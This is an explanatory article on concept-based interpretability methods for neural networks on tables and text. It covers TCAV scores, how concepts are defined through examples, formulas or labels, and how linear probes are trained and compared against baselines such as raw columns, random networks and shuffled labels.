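# Concept-based explanations for neural networks on tabular and text inputs

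## How concept explanations work on images, and what changes for tables and texts

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned, or why it gave a particular output, in terms a person would use, such as "striped", "rude service" or "bedrooms per person". A concept is a property of an input that people can name, and it need not be one of the network's input values. Researchers developed the main methods for image classifiers and turned to other kinds of data later. In 2023, Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues wrote in *TabCBM* that work on concepts had still mostly dealt with images and graphs and had left tables out of reach.

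A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input. A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations, so it represents each input as a point in a 500-dimensional space. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The gradient of the "zebra" logit with respect to a layer's activations is a list of slopes, one per activation. Each slope measures how fast the logit changes when that activation increases slightly and the others stay fixed. An algorithm sets the network's weights during training, and usually nothing in that process ties an activation to a word that people use.

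### Where rankings of single inputs fall short

The older way to explain a prediction is to rank the inputs. For an image, a saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to it. For text, a common method is to swap a token (a word or piece of a word) for a padding token and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this method. The same kind of swap is possible with the columns of a table.

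A list of pixel importances does not directly show whether stripes mattered to the prediction. Li notes in *Detecting Concepts* that the importance of one pixel usually conveys little. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) add in *Explaining Explainability* that even an accurate saliency map shows where a model focused but not what it focused on. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could reflect the stripes, the black-and-white palette or the outline of a horse. The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) attributes the problem to a mismatch in the level of abstraction, since people tend to group similar examples and reason with the groups.

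Some experimental evidence for this comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the best-known concept method. The researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on caption-free pictures then showed roughly how much it relied on the object and how much on the caption. Fifty online workers each saw saliency maps for one of two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They got the order right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study is small, but the caption was at the bottom of the picture, so the workers were judging location, which is what a saliency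 map should show best.

Ranking individual columns can also miss rules that depend on how columns combine. *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) used an artificial table in which the class depends only on whether the first two columns have the same sign. Neither column alone carries any information about the class, but the two together determine it. A ranking might well put both columns at the top and still leave out the rule, whereas the concept "first column positive, second negative" describes half of the rule. In a more ordinary case, *Concept backpropagation* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) studied bedrooms per person in a table of Californian housing, a concept that is a ratio of two columns and has no column of its own.

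Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) argue in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* that text explanation methods that score single tokens often pick out function words such as "the" and "is". They add that these methods treat tokens as independent and so lose the context that gives words their meaning.

### From example pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which an analyst can use to test, for example, whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The method has four steps and does not change the network.

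The analyst first collects pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures for comparison. The striped pictures do not have to come from the network's training data or show zebras; they can show shirts or awnings. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, records the activations, and fits a linear classifier to them. This classifier places a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, in the space of activations that separates the striped pictures from the others as well as possible. Nicolson and colleagues put its usual accuracy at 80 to 95%.

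The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side. Moving a set of activations in this direction makes them more like those of striped pictures, as measured by the classifier.

The last step measures how the class score responds to such a move. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$, scaled to length 1. The derivative of the score along the CAV is

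$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\varepsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\varepsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

The fraction compares the score before and after a tiny step along the CAV. The expression on the right gives the same number more cheaply, as the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. This number belongs to one input. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues take all inputs $X_k$ that carry the label $k$ and report the share for which the derivative is positive:

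$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

In a layer with only two activations, the unit CAV for stripes might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score for one picture might be (2, −1), so the score rises with the first activation and falls half as fast with the second. The derivative along the CAV is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4. A step of length 0.01 in that direction would raise the score by about 0.004, so the picture counts as positive. The angle between the gradient and the CAV is about 80 degrees. Li points out that the sign of the derivative depends only on this angle, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. If 70 of 100 zebra pictures are positive, the TCAV score is 0.7.

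The score measures how consistently the concept pushes inputs of a class towards or away from that class. A score near 1 means that it pushes almost every input towards the class, and a score near 0 means that it pushes almost every input away. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), a score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. The size of a positive derivative does not affect the score, so a picture with a derivative of 0.4 adds as much as one with a derivative of 40. The 0.7 here does not mean that stripes account for 70% of the prediction, or that 70 of the pictures have stripes.

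A single score of 0.7 is weak evidence. Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues refit the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one network, a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras failed this test. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Adding random examples reduces the CAV's variance in proportion to one over their number. But the score often remains unstable, which they attribute largely to inputs whose derivative is close to zero and changes sign when the CAV shifts slightly. They recommend averaging over several runs of modest size.

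On two widely used image networks, the method's results were mostly sensible: stripes mattered for zebras, and red mattered for fire engines. It also found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the labels the networks were trained to predict.

Two cautions apply before using the method on other data. Yeh and colleagues note that a TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction; the most important concept may be one that nobody thought to test. The more worrying caution comes from *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which audited a skin-cancer classifier for an artificial microscope-lens mark that appeared in none of its training pictures. CAV-based scores for the mark stayed high on audit pictures where it tended to occur with melanoma. The network could not have learned to use the mark, so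 the scores reflected a correlation in the audit data.

### What pictures supplied for free

Kim and colleagues worked only with image classifiers and left other types of data as future work. Their two formulas don't involve pixels directly; they use activations and a gradient, which networks for tables or text also have. The dependence on images comes from how people use the method.

People recognise visual concepts on sight, so an analyst can look through 30 pictures and remove the ones without stripes. Analysts can also check the finished CAV by looking at pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, a result that is easy to interpret at a glance. Examples are easy to find, since a search engine returns thousands of pictures of stripes, and an analyst who needs more can draw some.

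The third convenience is that images are continuous. A pixel can become 1% brighter, and the result is still a picture of the same thing. This matters less for the TCAV score, because it uses a derivative with respect to activations, which are continuous for every kind of input. It matters much more when someone changes the input itself and examines the result.

Even for pictures this last advantage has limits, because a small change leaves a picture looking like a picture but does not necessarily change it in a meaningful way. Hammersborg and Strümke tried to alter images directly to increase the presence of a concept, as measured by a probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from a layer's activations. The search could raise the probe's output by adding large amounts of faint noise, in which a person would see nothing of the concept. They therefore added an autoencoder, a network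 that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them, and changed those numbers instead.

### Tables

Tables are easier than images in one respect, because their columns have names. Wenkmann and Garreau obtained the concepts "male" and "female" for a census table by reading the sex column, without any outside examples. This works as long as the concept is a column or a simple rule over columns.

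Tables are harder to work with in other ways. Columns have different units, so a "small" change to a row means little until someone decides how many dollars of income count as much as one year of age. Columns also differ in type. Age can rise by a tenth, but there is no value a tenth of the way from engineer to nurse. Columns also constrain one another. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) gives the example of a row whose occupation switches from engineer to nurse. Working hours and income would probably have to change too, or the row would describe a person who is unlikely to exist. Neighbouring pixels also depend on one another, but an implausible row is harder to notice than a botched picture because it looks much like any other row.

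Pendyala and Choi showed that this can make a CAV unreliable. They argue that a person can paint a convincing striped picture by hand but cannot fill in a dozen columns for someone under 25 with values that fit together. To test the effect of mismatched values, they made up rows for a census table by drawing each column separately and at random from its range, sorted the rows by concept and fitted CAVs to them. The accuracy of the linear classifiers varied widely, and they judged the CAVs unreliable. They then did the same with the artificial table described earlier, whose columns are independent of one another, and got almost the same results as with the table's own rows. The comparison covers one real table and one type of network, but it suggests that the CAVs failed on the census table because the made-up rows ignored the relationships between columns. A generative model trained on the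 real rows gave usable examples, but it is one more model to train and trust.

### Texts

A text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a token such as "rude" can't be changed by a small amount. However, networks turn each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gradients can be computed with respect to those numbers. One of the word-ranking methods in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds up gradients along a straight line from the embeddings of a text made only of padding tokens to those of the real text. Gradients can be computed at the points in between, but these points generally don't correspond to any readable text.

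Changing the text itself means deleting or replacing whole tokens. Deletion often breaks the grammar and makes a language model's output erratic, so Amara and colleagues also try replacing words with neutral ones that another language model proposes or with antonyms from a dictionary. Chess positions pose a similar problem because a piece is either on a square or not. Hammersborg and Strümke could only add and remove pieces, and they trained a second network to recognise illegal positions and steer the search away from them.

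A concept in a text may not be tied to any single word. "We waited forty minutes and then had to fetch our own menus" is a complaint about service, but none of its words expresses the complaint alone. For film reviews, Wenkmann and Garreau used hand-picked lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as their example sets. Such lists are easy to make and suit sentiment, which a single adjective can express. They would be little help with implicit abuse, which contains no openly abusive words. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a study that used CAVs to measure how sensitive abusive-language classifiers are to implicit abuse. Someone has to read and judge whole passages to find examples of it. Recognizing stripes in an image takes neither an expert nor context, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes both in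 its definition of a text concept, which says that a domain expert, given enough context, can tell whether the concept is present.

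## What can count as a concept in a table or a text

A concept is a property that people can name, but published definitions disagree on what else it must satisfy. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) takes a concept to be, by default, anything that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". The same survey quotes a stricter definition from Poeta and colleagues, who count a property as a concept only if it is important for the model's decisions. The stricter definition is awkward for testing a model. For example, a bank that checks whether its loan model relies on nationality needs nationality to count as a concept even if the model turns out not to rely on it.

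Concepts are less clearly defined outside images. Lecture slides for the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) course list tables and speech among the areas where concepts are "ill-defined". Researchers mostly work without a general definition. They specify one concept at a time in a form that a program can use, and this form affects what later tests can detect.

### Examples, formulas, labels and ratings

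The form that asks least of the analyst is a pair of example sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, write them as

$$\mathcal{P}^c=\{x^{c,1},\dots,x^{c,N}\},\qquad \mathcal{N}^c=\{x^{\neg c,1},\dots,x^{\neg c,N}\},$$

where concept $c$ is present in every input of the positive set and absent from every input of the negative set. For "complains about the service", the positive set could hold 200 restaurant reviews with such a complaint and the negative set 200 without one. Nobody has to explain what makes a remark a complaint. A property with more than two values, such as colour, becomes several yes/no concepts, one for each value.

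A concept function puts the rule in writing. It takes an input $s$ and returns a value $f(s)$ for whether, or how strongly, the concept is present. Hammersborg and Strümke note that the function may draw on several features at once. Each row of their Californian table describes a group of homes in six columns: median income, median house age, rooms per household, bedrooms per household, population and people per household. Bedrooms per person is then

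$$f(s)=\frac{\text{bedrooms per household}}{\text{people per household}}.$$

With such a formula a program can label a million rows, including rows that nobody has collected.

A logical rule is a concept function that joins comparisons with AND, OR and NOT and returns only yes or no. For a census table, Pendyala and Choi use "age < 25" and "education = Doctorate", and for their artificial table "$X_1>0$ AND $X_2<0$". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* says that image researchers still lack a language for building complex concepts out of basic ones. Named columns provide a simple language for tables, where "under 25 with a doctorate" is just two comparisons joined with AND.

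Other concepts are labels that the analyst has but the network never received. For example, a hospital may hold a diagnosis code for every patient while the network receives only blood tests. Crabbé and van der Schaar used heartbeat recordings of 187 measurements each, in which cardiologists had marked types of abnormal beat, and a network trained only to tell normal beats from abnormal ones. Such labels come without a formula and may depend on information missing from the input. If a doctor chose the diagnosis code after a scan, no function of the blood tests will reproduce it exactly. One of the four heartbeat concepts is "unknown", which may reflect the limits of the cardiologists' categories more than any property of the heart.

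Some labels that seem to come from outside a table can be calculated from its columns. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer among 171,942 men, using age, a blood test, the tumour's stage and two Gleason scores, which grade how abnormal the tissue looks. Doctors summarise the outlook with a grade from 1 to 5. This grade is not one of the columns, but it is determined by the two Gleason scores. In the usual scheme, a primary score of 3 and a secondary score of 4 give grade 2, while 4 and 3 give grade 3, so the sum of the scores is not enough to determine the grade.

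Texts have no columns from which to compute a concept, so people often have to read and rate them. For the food quality in a restaurant review, readers might choose between "positive", "negative" and "not mentioned". The concept's specification then includes the question, the scale and the rule for combining several readers' answers. If three of five readers take "the portions were generous" as praise for the food and two take it as praise for the price, a majority vote produces the label "positive" and hides the disagreement. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) studied networks that first predict concepts and then use them to predict an output. It found that accurate concept labels are critical if a network is to recognise a concept by the features that carry its meaning. The experiments used images, but accurate labels are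 probably just as important for reviews.

A concept may also need more than one input. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes research on a chess program that separated static concepts, which are present in a single state, from dynamic concepts, which need a sequence of states. For a car, being on a highway is a static concept and accelerating is a dynamic one. Similarly, in a table with one row per hospital visit, "worsening kidney function" is a property of several rows.

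### Two published definitions for tables

Pendyala and Choi define a tabular concept as a Boolean predicate over columns, a statement that is true or false of each row. The predicate sorts rows into positive and negative examples automatically, so nobody has to collect them by hand, as they would collect pictures of stripes for an image concept. It also determines the distribution of each set of examples. If $D$ is the distribution of rows in the table, the positive examples for "age < 25" follow $\Pr_D(r \mid \text{age}<25)$ and the negative ones follow $\Pr_D(r \mid \text{age}\ge 25)$.

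Under this definition, a concept is either true or false of an input, so bedrooms per person has to become something like "more than half a bedroom per person". The definition also allows predicates that nobody would offer as an explanation, such as "age is 31 or 47 and the house number is odd". The analyst has to add the requirement that people can name the concept.

In 2023, Zarlenga and colleagues presented what they described as the first definition of a high-level concept for tabular data. Gupta and Narayanan summarise it as "nonlinear functions of correlated feature subsets". Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a definition. Pendyala and Choi had published their predicates the year before, and *Concept Tree* (2019) had already treated concepts as intuitive groups of variables, which an expert chooses or a program finds from correlations. However, a function specifies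 how the variables are combined, and a group does not. For example, bedrooms per household and people per household form the same group whether one divides or multiplies them.

Taken literally, the survey's wording conflicts with Pendyala and Choi's definition. The columns of their artificial table are independent, so "$X_1>0$ AND $X_2<0$" is a concept by their definition but combines no correlated features. A couple's total income would also fail to meet the survey's wording, because a sum is linear. This wording is only one sentence in a survey, and Zarlenga and colleagues may well allow for such cases. But a correlation requirement makes sense for their model, which can learn concepts without concept labels. Columns that rise and fall together are a reasonable place to look for one underlying thing, such as a group of genes active in the same cells. It is less clear why the columns should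 have to be correlated when a person has already named the concept.

### Ratios, "either but not both" and thresholds

Many of the usual tests look for a concept with a linear model, so it matters whether a concept is a linear function of the columns. Write $b$ for bedrooms per household and $o$ for people per household. A linear function has the form $w_1b+w_2o+t$, and one more person always changes it by the same amount. The ratio $b/o$ does not behave like that. In a two-bedroom home, a second person lowers it from 2 to 1, while a fifth person lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.4. Taking logarithms fixes this:

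$$\log\frac{b}{o}=\log b-\log o .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the logged columns, with weights of 1 and −1.

An analyst should compute a concept in the table's original units and then attach it to the normalised row. Hammersborg and Strümke normalised their table before training. Normalising often means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which may leave about half the homes with a "negative" number of bedrooms. Negative values have no real logarithm, and dividing one normalised column by another does not give bedrooms per person.

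Whether the ratio $b/o$ exceeds a threshold is an easier concept than the ratio itself, though the two sound nearly the same. Because $o$ is positive, $b/o>0.5$ holds exactly when $b-0.5\,o>0$, which is a linear rule in the raw columns. A probe that finds the yes/no concept may therefore have found only a weighted difference between two columns.

"Either but not both" is harder. Take two yes/no columns from a bank's customer table, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

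| Pays rent ($a$) | Has a mortgage ($m$) | Either | Either but not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose some linear score $w_1a+w_2m+t$ were positive exactly where the last column has a 1. The two middle rows would require $w_1+t>0$ and $w_2+t>0$, which add up to $w_1+w_2+2t>0$. The top and bottom rows would require $t\le 0$ and $w_1+w_2+t\le 0$, which add up to $w_1+w_2+2t\le 0$. These sums contradict each other, so no such score exists. With the product $am$ as an extra column, the concept is $a+m-2am$. A network can compute something like that product in its hidden layers, so a concept that is not linear in the columns may still be linear in the activations.

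Pendyala and Choi's artificial label extends this rule to ordinary numbers by setting the class to 1 when $X_1X_2<0$. They made each of the four combinations of signs a separate concept, two for each class, instead of testing the whole rule as one concept. In the yes/no version, every such combination is linear. For example, $a-m>0.5$ picks out customers who pay rent and have no mortgage. Splitting the concept makes it easier to find, but the reader of the explanation then has to combine the parts to recover the rule.

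The same layout can occur inside an image network. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras whose last layer separates the four classes with flat boundaries. Its training doesn't require a single flat boundary with tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, "striped" is an "either but not both" concept.

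A concept can also combine thresholds on several columns. Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome when at least three of five measurements, including waist size and blood pressure, cross set limits. This rule is linear in five yes/no columns that record whether each limit is crossed, since it only checks whether their sum reaches 3. It is not linear in the raw measurements, because very high blood pressure counts no more than blood pressure just over the limit and cannot make up for a normal waist size.

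### Engineered features, interactions and correlates

The same formula can serve as an engineered feature or as a concept. If an analyst adds bedrooms per person to the housing table as a seventh column, the network receives the number as an input, so finding it in the activations is no surprise. To use the formula as a concept, the analyst keeps it out of the inputs and checks whether the network has learned something equivalent. This is why Crabbé and van der Schaar stress that the cancer grade was not among their network's inputs.

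A feature interaction is a fact about how an output depends on its inputs: the effect of one column changes with the value of another. For a model $F$ with two yes/no inputs, its size is

$$F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0).$$

A model that outputs 1 for "either but not both" and 0 otherwise has an interaction of $0-1-1+0=-2$. But a model can depend on a concept made of two columns without any interaction between them. A model whose score is $\log b-\log o$ depends only on bedrooms per person, $b/o$, yet changing $b$ has the same effect at every value of $o$, so a search for interactions would find none. Conversely, a model may combine two columns through an interaction that people have no word for.

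Correlates are harder to rule out, because the data may contain nothing that separates them from the concept. Gupta and Narayanan give an example from Goyal and colleagues, in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A network can learn to use only orientation and still get a high TCAV score for colour. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which examines models trained on bird photographs, describes how the concept predictor itself can rely on context or on other properties that tend to occur with the concept. It may then predict several concepts when only some of them are present. In the housing table, homes with more bedrooms usually have more rooms of every kind, so "rooms per person" would pass many tests meant for "bedrooms per person". To tell them apart, the analyst needs homes where the two differ, such as studios with large kitchens.

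### Choosing the negative examples

When positive and negative examples define a concept, any difference between the two sets could be the concept. For example, an analyst who wants the concept "positive adjectives" might collect sentences such as "a warm and generous performance" and use lines of poetry as negative examples because they are easy to get in bulk. The two sets differ in their adjectives, but also in other vocabulary, line length, word order and capitalization at the start of each line. A linear classifier can use any of these differences, so "not verse" might be a better name for the direction it finds. Gupta and Narayanan list this dependence on the choice of negative examples as a weakness of CAVs.

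Changing only the adjectives within the same sentences would remove most of these differences. To define "positive", the analyst would also have to decide what it is opposed to, a decision that the poetry had obscured. The original sentence differs from "a cold and lazy performance" in being favourable. It differs from "a recent and televised performance" both in being favourable and in expressing a judgement, so a classifier that detects any judgement, good or bad, would separate those two just as well. That classifier would fail on a negative set containing both kinds of sentence.

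A logical rule determines which rows are negative, but it does not ensure that they match the positive rows in other respects. In a census, people under 25 are less likely to be married than everyone else and hardly any have a doctorate, so a classifier trained on the two groups might pick up marital status instead of age. Pendyala and Choi generated their census rows at random, without links between age and other features, so on average the two sets differed only in age. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the rows are less realistic.

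Matching is a compromise in which the analyst tries to pair each person under 25 with an older person who has similar values in the other columns. It works only to the extent that the table contains such people. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* supports the general idea, finding that networks need to see concepts in many different combinations to learn each one from the right features.

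### Omissions, and formulas that agree on the data

A letter of recommendation for a research post can be damning if it praises the candidate's punctuality and never mentions their research. "Omits the candidate's research" is an easy concept to name, and readers could rate letters for it, but no passage in the letter corresponds to it. It therefore fits badly with methods that treat concepts as pieces of text. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) describes one such method, an earlier model by Bouchacourt and Denoyer that explains a prediction by which excerpts from the text are present or absent. An excerpt can be absent, but every letter leaves out almost everything that could be said. The omission of research matters only because readers expect this kind of letter to discuss it, so a concept function for the omission has to take the kind of letter into account.

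Negative examples also need care, because letters that leave something out tend to be shorter, and a classifier could learn length instead of the omission. Cutting an unrelated paragraph from the negative examples would help. An analyst can remove a concept like "rude" by deleting words, but removing an omission requires adding a sentence about the research. Missing information can also be meaningful in a table, since a blank cell in a medical record may mean that a doctor saw no reason to order the test.

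The last difficulty is that different formulas can give the same answer on every available row. In the bank's table, "either" and "either but not both" differ only for customers who pay rent and also have a mortgage. If the bank has no such customers, the two rules label everyone identically, and perfect accuracy cannot show which one the network has learned. Yet only "either" is a linear rule, $a+m>0.5$. Hammersborg and Strümke warn more generally that finding a concept in a layer does not guarantee that the network builds it from the same information as the concept function. In this case, a loan application from someone who rents a flat in one city while paying off a house in another would show which rule the network has learned.

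Sometimes no real data could distinguish between two formulas for a concept. Suppose the housing table also listed the number of households, $h$, next to the population, $p$. Since people per household is $o=p/h$, bedrooms per person is both $b/o$ and $bh/p$. With 1,200 people in 400 households and 1.5 bedrooms per household, both formulas give 0.5. Suppose an analyst studying the network then changes only people per household, from 3 to 2. The first formula now gives 0.75, and the second still gives 0.5. The edited row is inconsistent, so it will never appear in a census, but a method that changes one column at a time will produce many rows like it. The analyst can avoid the inconsistency by also raising the number of households to 600, after which both formulas give 0.75.

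## Detecting a concept in a network's activations

A network that receives bedrooms per household and people per household as separate columns might or might not compute their ratio. Concept detection tests whether a simple probe can recover this ratio from the activations of one of the network's layers. High probe scores are common and easy to overrate, especially when the concept is a short formula over the input.

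### Training and scoring a probe

A large study of chess illustrates the procedure. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested which human chess concepts a probe could detect in its network. They took many concept functions from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose code contains formulas for concepts such as king safety, and wrote 116 more. They computed these functions for every position in 100,000 recorded games, then removed duplicates so that no position appeared in both the training and test data. In a housing table, computing a concept function could mean dividing one column by another in every row.

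They then ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations of one layer, 16,384 numbers per position. The probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Write $L(s_i)$ for the activations of input $s_i$, $f(s_i)$ for the value of the concept function, $w$ for the weights and $t$ for an offset. For a yes/no concept, training looks for the $w$ and $t$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sigma\big(w\cdot L(s_i)+t\big)-f(s_i)\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1+\lambda|t|,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

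The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the first term is the average squared error. The term $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe is sparse and uses only some of the activations. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the training set. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, using a separate set of positions.

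For a numerical concept, the analyst drops $\sigma$ and changes nothing else, because $\sigma$ never exceeds 1 and a concept such as bedrooms per person can be 1.5. Hammersborg and Strümke use this pair of losses for their housing table. Other losses are also common. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does.

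The last step is to score the probe on inputs that it did not see in training. For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues report

$$r^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of the concept}} .$$

If bedrooms per person has a variance of 0.04 and the probe's mean squared error is 0.01, then $r^2$ is 0.75. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative positions and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Balance matters because if 5% of patients have heart failure, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* handles imbalance by averaging the accuracy on positive examples with the accuracy on negative examples, which gives such a probe 50%.

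The weight vector of a yes/no probe is a concept activation vector, apart from its length. TCAV uses the vector's direction, whereas concept detection only measures how well the probe classifies new inputs.

### What the score measures

A layer's activations are computed from the input, so they cannot contain any information about a concept that the input lacks. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an image with scrambled pixels, which still contains all the original information but in a form that is much harder to use. Similarly, the raw columns already determine bedrooms per person completely. A probe can show that the network has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

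Probes found some surprisingly complex concepts in AlphaZero's activations. Halfway through the network's 20 layers, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75, but only after AlphaZero had trained considerably. The $r^2$ for threats peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply, so an analyst who looked only at the last layer would have missed the concept. Among the positions where the probe for overall evaluation differed most from Stockfish, it favoured White too much in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

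A probe can score well on a concept that the network's output does not depend on. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares language networks trained on tasks that require a property, such as verb tense, with networks trained on tasks that do not. Probes for the property scored about the same on both when the networks learned their word embeddings from scratch.

A low score isn't conclusive either. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence that a concept is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe failed at one point in the network. The sparsity penalty can cause such failures. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a layer with one activation per chessboard square that signals "the queen here can be captured". A sparse probe might keep only the squares where this happens often and miss the rest. McGrath and colleagues also see no natural cut-off between 0 and 1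 above which a concept counts as present, so it is better to compare scores than to read them alone.

### Three comparisons

For a table, the most useful baseline is the same probe on the raw columns. Take the product $ab$ of two independent columns. If both are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear probe on the raw columns gets an $r^2$ of 0. If both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gets 0.86, because the product then mostly rises when either column does. A hidden-layer score of 0.9 would be a large improvement over the baseline in the first case but a small one in the second. The yes/no concept "more than half a bedroom per person" is a linear rule in the raw columns, so the baseline is close to perfect and a hidden layer can barely improve on it. Chess concepts such as "the opponent threatens mate" are far from linear in the placement of the pieces, so a linear probe on the raw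 input is a weaker baseline.

For text, word counts can serve the same purpose as raw columns in tabular data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes a classifier that uses only surface features of the text. *Excess Separability* calls for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of examples.

The next comparison is with an untrained network that has the same layers but random weights. The "either but not both" rule for rent and mortgage is not linear in its two columns, but those columns allow only four kinds of customer. A random layer with 500 nonlinear units turns these into four points in a 500-dimensional space, where a flat boundary can almost always separate any one or two of them from the rest. The rule then becomes perfectly readable even though the network has learned nothing. Random layers help more when a concept involves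 fewer columns and those columns take fewer values.

This happens with texts as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of BERT, a language network, with random weights. This is probably because even random weights give each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to be favourable. The paper recommends testing findings against randomised networks. For probing, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

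The easiest comparison is with a probe trained on shuffled labels. The analyst randomly shuffles the concept values among the training inputs, retrains the probe and scores it on correctly labelled inputs. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the activations and the concept, so the result shows how much scores vary by chance. This matters when the table is small or the analyst has tried many layers. For numerical concepts, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports the share of the shuffled probe's error that the real probe removes. If the shuffled probe's error is 8 and the real probe's is 2, that share is 0.75.

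A plain shuffle of the labels doesn't show how well a probe can do by memorising words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could still learn these meaningless labels by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is very weak evidence about the network.

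The equivalent for a table is a concept that depends on one column with few values, such as "works in a medical occupation". If the activations identify the occupation, a probe can learn which occupations are medical from its training labels. Training the probe on a random yes or no for each occupation would test for this. If it learns these labels equally well, the layer may contain no grouping of occupations.

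### Coefficients and products in TabPFN

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many synthetic tables that predicts on a new table without changing its weights. The user supplies labelled rows and the rows to predict, and the network processes them all together. In version 2, each row becomes a series of tokens, one for each column and one for the answer, and 12 layers pass information between columns and between rows. The activations for a row therefore depend on both the row and the labelled rows, which makes it harder to define what counts as one example for a probe.

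In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) made many tables of the form $z=\alpha x+\beta y$, each with its own coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and ran TabPFN on each one separately. They then trained a probe to predict a table's coefficients from all of its activations at one layer, joined end to end into a single example. The probe did poorly even on its training examples. They concluded that TabPFN encodes coefficients differently from one table to the next.

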